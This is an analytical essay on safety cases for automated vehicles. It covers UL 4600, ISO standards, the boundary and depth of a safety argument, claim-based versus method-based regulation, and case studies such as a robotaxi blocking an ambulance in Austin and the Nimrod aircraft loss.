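| Term | ISO 26262 | UL 4600 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm or loss | Physical injury or damage to people | Harm to people, animals, property or the environment | All of these, plus damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities" |
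| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Probability of a loss event combined with its severity | Probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to stakeholders |
| When a system is safe enough | No unreasonable risk | Overall risk meets the level set in the safety case | The system meets every safety constraint |

A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements impose on risk or on another aspect of the system. One constraint will usually cap the total risk. Others might forbid any increase in pedestrian deaths or require a full stop at every stop sign. The vehicle has to satisfy all of them, and a good result on one can't compensate for a failure on another.

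The main objection is that constraints can lead to more deaths. If rolling slowly through stop signs prevented enough rear-end collisions, a car that always stopped would be more dangerous overall. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce net safety, but reply that the law does not excuse a negligent death just because the driver saved other people, and that the public is unlikely to either. Koopman (2025) hypothesizes that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. These are good reasons to expect trouble for a company that ignores constraints, but weaker reasons to think that constraints reduce harm.

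The new definitions also leave the developer much discretion over which stakeholders to list and what to do when their requirements conflict. Passengers in a hurry and cautious pedestrians, for example, will surely have conflicting requirements.

### A robotaxi blocks an ambulance

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district. A Waymo robotaxi that was picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the street, in front of an ambulance. According to Axios, a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds later, and then needed nearly a minute to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a garage. Meanwhile, the ambulance looked for another route. The car didn't hit anything, and local officials told the Tribune that there was no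 significant impact on patient care.

Whether this event belongs in a safety case depends on the definitions:

- **ISO 26262** leaves the event out if the designers intended the car to stop when it was unsure, because then nothing malfunctioned.
- **ISO 21448** could include a car that fails to make way for a siren. It counts only injury to people, though, and Koopman and Widen find that it generally assumes losses will come from crashes. An engineer could include a patient who dies waiting, but might not think to.
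- **UL 4600** brings in the surroundings as well. Emergency scenes are explicitly in scope, and the item includes the remote staff and the procedure for moving the car. A delay that injures nobody is not clearly a loss, but risk depends on what could happen, so the case should still cover the chance that the next patient dies.
- **Koopman and Widen's definitions** include the event most directly. Obstructing an emergency service is a negative externality and so a loss in itself, whether or not anyone can trace an injury to it.

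For a developer using UL 4600, the relevant part of the case might look like this. The one-minute limit is invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own limit.

- Sub-claim: the robotaxi service does not cause unacceptable delays to emergency vehicles.
  - Sub-claim: the car notices an approaching emergency vehicle and clears its path, even in the middle of a manoeuvre.
    - Evidence: tests with lights and sirens during U-turns and passenger pick-ups.
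  - Sub-claim: if the car gets stuck, someone can move it within one minute.
    - Evidence: timed drills, including some that simulate a citywide outage.
  - Sub-claim: other robotaxis keep away from the street until it is clear.
    - Evidence: simulations, and records of how the fleet reacted to earlier blockages.

The Austin incident counts against the first two of these narrower claims. The car got stuck halfway through a U-turn, and the officer took about a minute and a half to clear the street after scanning the code. The second claim also relies on police officers who don't work for the developer. At the San Francisco hearing, SFCTA reports, city officials said removing stalled cars was not their responsibility, and Waymo agreed there was too much reliance on first responders. A developer therefore can't assume first responders will help. During the blackout, Waymo cars delayed one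 ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

The example also shows a weakness in UL's argument about snow, which treats stopping in the lane as a safe way to end a trip. Koopman and Widen want the analysis of such stops to cover what happens afterwards, including disruption to emergency services. If a snowstorm stops many robotaxis at once, they could block the streets when ambulances are busiest.

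#### The regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). It had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this inability a "functional insufficiency", a term also used in ISO 21448, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". This makes it hard for a developer to exclude emergency scenes from a safety case as unforeseeable.

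The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified the target as Waymo, which then had driverless operations in 11 American cities. The letter establishes that the problem recurs but not how large it is, since it gives no number of incidents and no comparison with human drivers. NHTSA asked developers to focus on a fix immediately and arranged to meet them by the end of the month. In November Waymo filed a recall to improve how its cars respond to police and emergency workers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed.

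### Too wide or too narrow

A very wide boundary would bring in claims that a developer has little hope of supporting. Koopman and Widen's list of safety problems includes robotaxis drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. That could increase deaths, but the number depends on fares, timetables and city budgets that no robotaxi company controls. Work on such claims leaves reviewers less time to examine parts of the vehicle such as the brakes, and may delay a vehicle that would save lives. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND report in which Kalra and Groves argued for deploying automated vehicles once they are even modestly safer than human drivers.

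Koopman and Widen concede that analysing every hazard in the wider transport system is typically beyond a developer's resources. They suggest rules of behaviour instead, such as pulling out of the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights on is nearby, even if the car calculates no risk of a collision. Engineers can test whether a car obeys this rule without modelling the city's fire service, so a wide boundary need not require as much work as it seems to.

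A narrow boundary mostly harms people other than the developer. A developer saves money by leaving ambulance delays out of its safety case, and the patients who wait longer have probably never heard of the safety case. Companies may also resist a wider boundary. Austin's school district told The Texas Tribune that Waymo at first rejected the district's assessment that its cars threatened students by illegally passing school buses, and refused to pause operations during pick-up and drop-off hours. Waymo issued a software recall the following month.

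Given these incentives, the boundary of a safety case is more likely to be too narrow than too wide. A sensible default is to include any loss that the developer could reduce by changing the vehicle or its supporting services, and to record the rest as assumptions for others to check. The case would then cover blocked ambulances. The city's transport planners would be mostly responsible for the effect on bus ridership, and would need the developer's passenger figures to study it.

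## How required sub-claims set a minimum depth

After drawing the boundary of a safety case, the developer still has to decide how closely to examine each thing inside it. A rule that said only "provide a safety case" would leave this decision entirely open. A robotaxi company could comply with one claim and one test report:

- Claim: the robotaxi is safe enough for the streets of this city.
  - Evidence: a report of 10,000 miles of test driving without a serious accident.

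This has the form of a safety case, but the evidence gives almost no support to its claim. A car a hundred times as deadly as human drivers would kill somebody only about once in 740,000 miles, so it would very likely pass the same test.

Real safety cases are surely better than this, but outsiders often can't tell how much better. Loba and colleagues find that manufacturers' published safety reports frequently lack a coherent line of argument and only imply one. Aurora has published the first four levels of its argument, but without any evidence for the claims.

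UL 4600 rules out the one-claim case by listing narrower claims and topics that a conforming case has to include.

### Breadth and depth

The breadth of a safety case is the range of topics it covers, and its depth is how far the author breaks each topic down. A case with a one-sentence claim about each of 300 hazards is broad but shallow, while one that breaks the brake controller down into individual components and never mentions maps is deep but narrow. Both could be long, so page count doesn't reveal either problem.

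A list of required topics adds breadth to a safety case, and it can also add depth if some entries are narrow. Suppose a standard requires a claim about how often a robotaxi's software fails to detect a pedestrian. This claim is too narrow to support "the robotaxi is safe" directly, so the author has to explain that a missed pedestrian may lead to a collision, that such collisions are one of several ways for the robotaxi to hit people, and that the total risk from all of them is acceptable. Each step needs its own claim, so a required sub-claim four levels below the top means the argument has at least four levels. Below that sub-claim, the author can stop at a single test or add separate claims for rain, darkness and children.

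This minimum is less rigid than it sounds, because UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a layout. An author could in principle put a thousand required sub-claims directly under the top claim, making the argument only one level deep. But the case must also be compelling and comprehensible, and nobody can explain in one step why a thousand unrelated statements make a car safe. The standard determines how narrow the claims must become, and authors add the levels in between to explain how those claims support the top claim.

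### Clauses and prompt elements

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, and a list of prompt elements follows it. The prompt elements come in four grades, which differ roughly in how easily a developer may deviate from them:

| Grade | What the developer has to do | When the developer may leave the topic out |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Address the topic in the safety case | Never |
| Required | Address the topic in the safety case | Only if the topic inherently cannot apply to the item, with a recorded reason |
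| Highly recommended | Address the topic or justify leaving it out | With a recorded reason |
| Recommended | Consider the topic as good practice | Freely |

An independent assessor later checks the recorded reasons.

Koopman and Widen note that summing the risks from all hazards is only highly recommended in UL 4600. A developer can therefore conform to the standard without calculating the sum, provided that it records its reason for not doing so.

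A developer can address a difficult condition, such as snow, by excluding it from the vehicle's scope. But UL does not assume that a vehicle will drive only in orderly surroundings with lanes and signals. If the vehicle can't operate anywhere else, its safety case must explicitly exclude all other places. Forgetting the subject therefore leaves a gap in the safety case, whereas under the opposite default the same omission would have been accepted as a limit on the scope.

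Many prompt elements mainly add breadth. Mobility Engineering mentions lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on freshly paved black road. Each topic takes only a sentence to raise, but few teams would reach either by breaking down a general claim about safety.

Other required sub-claims set a minimum depth of evidence. Clause 8.4.1 calls for a claim that perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, performs acceptably. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the voting draft, the developer must support this claim with at least two measurements, the false negative rate (the share of real objects that the system misses) and the false positive rate (how often it reports objects that aren't there). The developer may add "other relevant metrics"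 and choose the tests that produce the numbers.

The clause needs both rates because a developer could easily achieve either one alone. Software that reported a pedestrian in every image would never miss one, but the car would keep braking unnecessarily, and other drivers would run into it. Software that reported no pedestrians would never raise a false alarm.

### A pedestrian at night

The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework of Wagner and Carlan shows how such a clause fits into a complete argument. Its top claim is "The autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in the considered operational design domain". The autonomous driver is the system that senses the surroundings and drives the vehicle. The vehicle needs a wider safety case of its own.

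Three "pillars" support the top claim. Under "Live It Right", the organisations that build and operate the vehicle must not set low targets because they expect later updates to fix the bugs, or use immature safety practices for machine learning as an excuse to neglect established practices elsewhere. "Engineer It Right" covers the design. Under "Operate It Right", operational controls, such as routes that avoid school zones, must be in place, and the causes of danger must occur about as often on the road as the engineers predicted.

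Accident data are too scarce before deployment to support the top claim alone, so Wagner and Carlan base the decision to deploy on "positive trust balance", a combination of testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture and feedback after release. None of its three pillars would be convincing alone. Wagner and Carlan can assign all five main branches of Aurora's argument to these pillars, so the two frameworks cover similar ground under different headings.

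In the second pillar, engineers trace hazards to their causes in three stages. They first list the possible losses and the hazards that could lead to them (preliminary hazard analysis). They then assign each hazard to functions such as perception, prediction and planning (functional hazard analysis). Finally, they assign the functions to individual components and look for hardware failures and software defects. They can give each cause they find a share of the total permitted risk.

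Here is one branch in full, down to detecting a pedestrian at night. The top claim and the pillars are Wagner and Carlan's, slightly shortened. Everything below the pillars, including the numbers, is illustrative.

- Top claim: the autonomous driver is safe enough for its operational design domain.
  - Pillar: the organisations that build and operate the vehicle are safe.
  - Pillar: the system is safe by design.
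    - Sub-claim: the risk of hitting a pedestrian stays within its share of the total.
      - Sub-claim: the car predicts where pedestrians will go and brakes in time.
      - Sub-claim: the car's perception of pedestrians is acceptable.
        - Sub-claim: the car rarely reports pedestrians who are not there.
        - Sub-claim: the car rarely misses pedestrians who are there.
          - Sub-claim: by day, the miss rate is within its limit.
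          - Sub-claim: at night on lit streets, the car misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians who step into its path.
            - Evidence: staged trials with dummies in dark clothing, simulations, and recordings from night drives.
          - Sub-claim: the car does not use unlit streets at night.
            - Evidence: tests of the route planner and the map.
  - Pillar: the system operates safely, and the operator deals with hazards that appear in service.

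Clause 8.4.1 requires a further level of sub-claims, one for each error rate. Without it, an author might have stopped at "the car's perception of pedestrians is acceptable" and attached a report of successful test drives.

The split between day and night comes from the operational design domain. Suppose the software misses pedestrians in 1% of daytime images and 10% of night images. If only 5% of the test images show night scenes, the overall miss rate is

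0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

The combined result for day and night looks nearly as good as the daytime result, even though the car performs ten times worse in the dark. The top claim covers the whole operational design domain, so if that domain includes night driving, a careful author will add a level of sub-claims and report day and night separately.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 also needs support. In this example, the developer allows for one such collision per 100 million miles of night driving, and expects a pedestrian to step in front of the car once every 10,000 miles. The car will therefore meet 10,000 such pedestrians over that distance and can miss only one, assuming every miss leads to a collision.

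Ordinary driving can't realistically show that the car stays within this limit. To be 95% confident of it, the developer would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss, which at this frequency would take 300 million miles. The developer will have to use staged trials and simulations too, and their results count only if dummies resemble people and simulated darkness resembles real darkness. These are further claims that need their own evidence. UL includes inaccurate simulation models and biased training data in the scope of the standard, so the branch can't end with a simulation result.

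Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, draw confidence in a machine-learning sensor both from its performance in real and simulated trials and from how its makers built it, including whether the training data were adequate. For our camera, evidence of how it was built might include a count of the people in dark clothing in the training images.

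### Adding up the doubts

The branch about night detection is one of many, and some doubt remains about each, so even small doubts can add up quickly.

Suppose that an author splits the top claim into *n* sub-claims, and that the top claim must be true if the list of sub-claims is complete and every sub-claim on it is true. This is the deductive style of argument that Rushby proposed. Let d₀ be the probability that the list is incomplete, and let d₁ to dₙ be the probabilities that the individual sub-claims are false. The top claim can be false only if at least one of these things has gone wrong, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

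P(top claim is false) ≤ d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

As an illustration, take a 5% doubt about the list and 20 sub-claims with a doubt of 1% each:

5% + 20 × 1% = 25%

An engineer who was 99% sure of every sub-claim could therefore have up to a 25% chance of being wrong about the overall claim.

The 25% is an upper limit, however the doubts are related. If they are independent, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99²⁰, or about 22%. If errors tend to occur together, for instance because one faulty set of test data supports many of the sub-claims, the probability could be as low as 5%. Even if there is an error, the top claim might be true, since a hazard missing from the list may turn out to be harmless.

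The 25% is an upper bound on the probability that the safety claim is false, not the probability of a crash. A false claim could mean that the car is slightly more dangerous than its target allows or a hundred times more dangerous, and the sum doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The calculation also gives a rough idea of where more work would help. Eliminating all doubt about the 20 sub-claims would still leave the 5% doubt about the list. Prompt elements mainly help reduce this doubt, because a list that many companies and reviewers contributed to is less likely to omit something important than a single team's list. But eliminating the doubt about the list would still leave 20% from the sub-claims. To lower the limit to 10% without improving the list, the developer would have to reduce the doubt about each sub-claim from 1% to 0.25%.

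Greater depth can make the sum look worse. With 40 sub-claims at 1% each, the limit rises to 45%, and with 100 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The vehicle is no more dangerous. The author has only written down doubts that the shorter case left unstated, or made cautious estimates that add up to too much. Comparing the sums of safety cases with different depths would therefore be a mistake, and could reward the company that examined its vehicle less closely.

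Each further split also adds doubt about whether its list of sub-claims is complete. In our example, five splits separate the top claim from the night-time claim. If each has a 1% chance of omitting something important, together they add about a 5% chance of an omission, on top of any doubt about the quality of the night trials. A long chain of claims is worthwhile only if each split removes more doubt than it adds.

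The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure a doubt of 1%. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" very much a research topic. In many situations, they expect engineers to work qualitatively, dealing with each doubt until the engineers judge it no longer significant. Loba and colleagues mention subjective logic, which combines degrees of belief while tracking uncertainty, as a possible quantitative approach. The sum of doubts is still a useful warning about the qualitative method, because a reviewer who considers 20 doubts separately may find each insignificant and never ask how large they are together.

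### Looking for reasons to doubt

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that limits confidence in a safety case. For example, if nobody has tested the camera in fog, any claim that covers foggy nights has an assurance deficit. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a particular claim, inference or piece of evidence.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. For our night-time claim, an example would be a recording of the car driving past a pedestrian in a dark coat without detecting them. An undercutting defeater removes some of the support for a claim without showing that it is false.

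Undercutting defeaters can be hard to spot. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in 10% of night images. An engineer argues that this is harmless because the camera takes ten images before the car has to brake, and the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. This assumes that the misses are independent. But a coat that is hard to see in the first image will probably be hard to see in the next nine, so the true figure could be much higher, perhaps close to 10%. The claim that the car rarely misses pedestrians may still be true, but the calculation does not support it. The developer could repair the argument by counting missed pedestrians instead of missed images, which is why the night-time claim in our example counts people.

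Engineers can look for defeaters by starting from common sources of doubt, such as a missing hazard, the author's personal bias or tests that covered too little. They can also write a counter-case, which is an argument that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where people from the Ministry of Defence, Dstl and outside organisations looked for defeaters in their templates. Outsiders are useful because the author of an argument is usually already convinced by it.

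Answering a defeater usually makes the case deeper. For a rebutting defeater, the author can add a sub-claim that denies it, such as "the car detects pedestrians in dark coats", and support that sub-claim with new trials. If the trials fail, the developer has to change the car or narrow the claim. Answering defeaters adds depth where somebody has found a reason for doubt, whereas a standard's list of required sub-claims sets the same minimum for every developer.

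#### Where the author may stop

Evidence should be able to refute each of the lowest claims as well as support it. The author can use this as a practical test of whether to stop dividing a claim into sub-claims. For example, a trial could refute the claim that the car misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, but no particular trial could refute "the perception software is robust", because the author could always say that robustness meant something else.

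A branch may also end in an assumption, which Bloomfield and colleagues define as a claim the author asserts as true without justification. Assumptions are sometimes unavoidable, but they are also an easy way to end a difficult branch, so readers should look at them early.

A chain of sub-claims can also end at someone else's safety case. For instance, the autonomous driver relies on the vehicle's brakes, and the brake supplier may have already argued that they work. Wagner and Carlan propose interfaces between such cases that list each case's assumptions and guarantees. If the perception team assumes a stopping distance of 30 metres and the brake supplier guarantees 35, the interface would show the mismatch.

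Even where evidence supports a claim directly, the author has to judge whether the support is strong enough, and there is no formula for this. Another level of sub-claims might reduce the remaining doubt, or it might only add paperwork to a claim that was already among the best supported in the case. A sensible author will work next on the branch where the doubt is greatest and the consequences of error are worst, even if the existing claims there already meet the standard's minimum.

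### A floor that could become a ceiling

A team could write a paragraph under every prompt element and stop there, even if its car had a hazard that nobody on the standards panel had thought of. The team would then be using the list as a checklist, which would set a maximum for its work as well as a minimum. The third edition of UL 4600 has 291 pages, and few engineers will want to look for more topics after working through all of them.

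UL declares the standard's lists of prompt elements non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever else is relevant to the vehicle and its operational design domain. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman likewise says that teams may omit topics that don't apply to their vehicle and expand the case to cover concerns unique to it. He told Mobility Engineering that "you only have to do the stuff that matters", although people who see such a thick document assume they must do everything in it.

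The reply answers the objection in principle but only partly in practice. A reviewer can point to the prompt element when a team skips a listed topic, but for an unlisted one the reviewer has to think of the hazard and then persuade the team that it matters. The team will put more effort into avoiding the omissions that are easier to catch.

Koopman's remark also creates a difficulty, because somebody has to decide what matters. The recorded reasons for deviations help with this if they are specific. A reader can easily check a reason such as "the car never leaves the city, and the city has no level crossings", but "not relevant to our design" gives them nothing to check. A case with hundreds of such vague entries would be a box-ticking exercise.

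Templates for the argument pose a similar risk. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two extremes. One is like a legal template for a will, where someone else has done the thinking and the user fills in the details. The other is like a blank word-processor template, which handles routine matters and leaves the hard thinking to the user. They want their own templates to help people develop and explain their understanding. Wagner and Carlan also report that it was hard to provide enough content without over-prescribing the details. Their published levels focus on processes, and each company has to add the specifics of its own vehicle.

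Such a framework can also serve as a standard for assessing other people's safety cases. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, traces developers' arguments to safety cases that others have already reviewed, including his own framework. This should reveal missing branches early, but it could also encourage developers to copy the reference argument and so all share its omissions.

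The list can grow as people discover new hazards. According to Koopman, UL planned to update the standard every year or two, but the committee was wary of changing it too often because each change can force developers to rework their safety cases. Developers may therefore use an older version for a reasonable transition period and still claim conformance. As a result, a newly discovered hazard may be missing from the required minimum for some time. Meanwhile, developers have to add it themselves.

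The objection is a good reason not to treat a complete list as proof that the case is complete, but it does little to justify abolishing the list. A team that stops as soon as it has met the minimum would probably have stopped even earlier without one. The list does harm only if it distracts a careful team from hazards it would otherwise have found. Researchers could study how often this happens by having teams analyse the same vehicle with and without the list.

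### Deriving the structure from requirements

Prompt elements determine much of what goes into a safety case, but not which main branches it should have. Two competent teams could use the same elements and produce arguments that a reviewer would struggle to compare. To reduce this variation, Loba and colleagues based their proposed layout on ten explicit requirements. They derived the first eight from published work on safety cases and the last two from their own experience of what people outside a company need to follow its argument.

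| The safety argument must include | Basis |
|---|---|
| A risk argument, which explains how the developer reduces risk | Published work |
| A confidence argument, spread through the case, on why readers should trust the risk argument | Published work |
| An argument that the developer follows the relevant standards | Published work |
| An argument that the developer obeys the law | Published work |
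| A division of the risk argument into a product branch and a process branch | Published work |
| An account of the hazards and the measures against them | Published work |
| The whole life cycle, including operation after release | Published work |
| The organisation behind the process, including its safety culture | Published work |
| An explanation of the system, its use and the company's terms for outsiders | Authors' experience |
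| An account of the methods for dealing with uncertainty in the argument | Authors' experience |

Each branch of the resulting argument can be traced to at least one of these requirements, so an engineer who wants to delete a branch can look up why it is there. A reviewer who finds no branch for a requirement knows that something is missing. Loba and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks, including Wagner and Carlan's, for not justifying their structure in this way.

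The confidence argument is "spread through the case" because its parts attach to particular places in the risk argument. Engineers mark these places with assurance claim points, which are labels on a GSN diagram that link to a separate argument for why a step or a piece of evidence deserves trust. In our example, a label next to the simulation results might link to an argument that the simulated darkness is realistic. Keeping that argument separate lets the author add detail without obscuring the main argument about pedestrians.

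The night-time claim would go in the product branch, where the developer sets two kinds of acceptance criteria, or limits on risk. Global criteria cover the vehicle's overall performance, measured statistically, and scenario-based criteria cover particular situations, such as a pedestrian crossing a lit street at night. For each criterion, the developer has to argue that it reflects stakeholders' expectations, that the vehicle meets it, and that the vehicle will continue to meet it in service. These three claims add a level of argument under every criterion, even if UL 4600 has no prompt element about that criterion.

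However, the ten requirements mostly add breadth rather than depth. They don't mention perception or miss rates, and a claim as general as "the developer has mitigated all identified hazards" could formally satisfy the requirement about hazards. A developer would still need the narrower entries in UL 4600, or a determined reviewer, to get from that claim to one about detecting pedestrians in dark coats.

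Tracing a branch to a requirement also shows only where the branch came from. If the published work that inspired the requirement is mistaken, the branch may be unnecessary, or an important one may be missing. Loba and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of an argument is always subjective to some extent. Their definition of a sound argument also depends on judgement, because domain experts must consider the remaining uncertainty small enough.

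So far, Loba and colleagues have applied the requirements to a detailed argument from a German research project on automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. They have described the argument's main principles but not the full argument. They plan to use the same requirements to assess arguments published by other developers. That would be a harder test, because those developers wrote their arguments without the requirements in mind.

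## Prescribing claims or prescribing methods

UL 4600 mostly prescribes claims and topics, and leaves the choice of tests and techniques to the developer. Such a standard is claim-based, while a method-based standard specifies the tests and techniques. Kelly (2003) described a marked shift in Europe from prescriptive codes to arguments that developers construct themselves. It is hard to say whether this shift improved safety, because hardly anyone has measured its effect.

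### One safety need, two rules

Suppose a regulator wants the learned software that detects pedestrians for a robotaxi to be reliable enough. The regulator could write a method rule:

> The developer shall test the detector on at least 100,000 images from outside the training data, one fifth of them from night drives. Two people shall check the labels on every image. The detector shall find at least 99% of the pedestrians.

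Or the regulator could write a claim rule:

> The safety case shall support the claim that the car detects pedestrians reliably enough to stay within its limit on overall risk, everywhere in its operational design domain.

Both rules are invented, but they show how the work differs.

| | Method rule | Claim rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Collect and label the images, run the test, and improve the detector until it passes | Work out how reliable the detector has to be, choose the evidence, and explain why it is enough |
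| What the assessor must judge | Whether the developer ran the test as described | Whether the argument is convincing, and what it leaves out |
| What makes the rule out of date | Designs that the test doesn't fit, or progress that makes the pass mark too easy | Designs that don't fit the wording of the claim |

The method rule is the same for every car, whatever job the car does. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour and about 51 metres from 60, not counting reaction time. At 60, the detector therefore has to detect people at roughly four times the distance, where they fill about a sixteenth as many pixels. A developer could pass the test with pictures of people a few metres away and then deploy the car on a 60 mile-per-hour road. Under the claim rule, the developer would have to explain why those pictures are enough, and would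 struggle to do so. The regulator could add a distance to the method rule, and later requirements about rain and children, but each addition would address only a problem that somebody had already noticed.

Suppose a developer replaces the separate detector with a single network trained to steer directly from video. The network produces no list of pedestrians to score, so nobody can apply the method rule until the regulator rewrites it. The claim rule needs only a small change, from "detects pedestrians" to "avoids hitting pedestrians", but that change shows that claims can go out of date too. UL 4600's clause on false negative and false positive rates, for example, assumes that the vehicle has a perception component with outputs to count. A claim about harm will stay applicable longer than a claim about a component, but it is harder to support because collisions are much rarer than missed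 detections.

### The case for claims

Prescribed methods tie developers to the technology that the standard's committee knew. The main aviation software standard took ten years to move from version B to version C, as Rushby notes in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson similarly argues that rulemaking for offshore oil could never have kept up with the technology and would have stifled innovation, including in safety. Wilkinson helped to develop the British offshore regime after Piper Alpha and was replying to a critic of safety cases, so this is partly a defence of his own work. The argument seems even stronger for learned software, whose design can change completely within a few years.

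Somebody also has to decide whether 100,000 images are enough. Under the method rule, a committee decides once for everyone and may never record its reasons. The claim rule makes each developer give reasons that apply to its own vehicle, and a developer doing this might discover that all of its night images show dry roads. There is some testimony that writing a safety case has this effect. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by Vectra Group, which found that some offshore companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing one.

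Prescribing claims also makes gaps between methods easier to see. Suppose a standard requires one test for pedestrians and another for cyclists. A person pushing a bicycle might appear in neither, and a developer who passed both tests would have no reason to notice. If the standard required a claim that the car detects every kind of road user it can meet, the developer would have to list the kinds and argue that the list is complete. The developer could still forget people pushing bicycles, but a reviewer could check the list for omissions.

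Following a prescribed method does not show that a product is safe. Rushby explains that early assurance methods were retrospective. People investigated accidents and then required practices that would prevent a recurrence. This approach works well for building codes, because new buildings mostly fail in the same ways as old ones, but it does little to anticipate new kinds of failure. A developer who has followed the method still needs some reason to believe that it works for this kind of product, and stating that reason means writing at least a short safety argument.

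### Aviation software as a counterexample

The best evidence against this last argument is DO-178C, the standard for software on commercial aircraft. It has an excellent record, yet it contains no explicit argument for why meeting the standard is enough. Rushby reported in 2015 that modern aircraft were extraordinarily safe and that nobody had traced a serious incident to software that failed to implement its requirements. Some incidents came from faulty software requirements, which other standards cover.

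DO-178C is less prescriptive than our method rule. It sets objectives, for example that the software's high-level requirements should be accurate, unambiguous and free of conflicts. Developers can use alternative methods if they can explain how those methods meet the objectives. Rushby thinks this explanation is hard to write because the standard doesn't explain its own methods.

Rushby reconstructed the argument behind one section of the standard, on reviewing high-level requirements, to see what such an explanation would look like. The natural claim is that these requirements correctly represent what the whole system needs from its software. Two sub-claims support it, that the software requirements include everything the system needs, correctly specified, and that they include nothing else. The section has objectives for both sub-claims, plus five more whose purpose is less obvious. One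 is that the requirements should be verifiable. Rushby suggests that this objective gives confidence in the others, since reviewers can compare two sets of requirements more reliably if each statement is precise enough to check.

Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives for the most critical software, 33 of which need an independent check, and 26 for the least critical of the four levels, five of which do. If meeting all 71 makes a compelling case, meeting 26 must make a weaker one, but because the argument is missing, nobody can say how much weaker. An engineer who wants to replace one of the 71 with a new technique likewise can't tell how the change would affect the strength of the case.

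Aviation's safety record shows that products can be very safe under a standard that doesn't require a safety case. It doesn't show that the standard made them safe, because the industry also has cautious manufacturers, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, accept that aviation software has a good safety record but conclude that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, "or even what that means". Rushby says much the same of DO-178C, and infers that we can't easily predict how it would perform with unmanned or more autonomous aircraft.

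DO-178C is mainly about showing that software does what its requirements specify, but nobody can write complete requirements for what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers train pedestrian detectors on examples. This is another reason DO-178C's record is weak evidence that a similar standard would work for learned perception. The record is still a good reason to keep using DO-178C for conventional aircraft software.

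### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Wilkinson was replying to her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Hawkins draws from her work three main problems with safety cases. The first is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to ignore evidence against it. An author whose top claim is "the system is safe" starts from the conclusion. The other two make this bias worse. If engineers write the case after they finish the design, they face pressure to show that the product is safe because changing it would be expensive. If they treat the case as paperwork, nobody will use it to improve the product.

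*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The bias may also spread to the regulator, who reads the developer's reasoning and can come to share its assumptions.

#### The Nimrod

The standard example of all three problems is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance plane. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had produced the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a government-commissioned inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed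 the key dangers.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from Haddon-Cave's review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In it, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case process went wrong. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The parties signed it off during a slide presentation, when 40% of the risks were still open or lacked proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Fuel was close to pipes at 400 degrees in a bay with no fire suppression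 system, and the safety case did not address this.

The Nimrod is one example, and it drew attention because an aircraft was lost, so we can't infer from it how often safety cases fail. It is good evidence that a long and expensive one can fail completely. The danger was familiar, and a simple method rule, such as "fit fire suppression wherever fuel runs near a hot surface", would have identified the bay at once. But someone would have had to write that rule and apply it to an aircraft from the 1960s, and many of the shortcomings that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases would be just as harmful under method rules. He found that consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote reports in a repetitive format, and that auditors checked the process but not whether the content was right.

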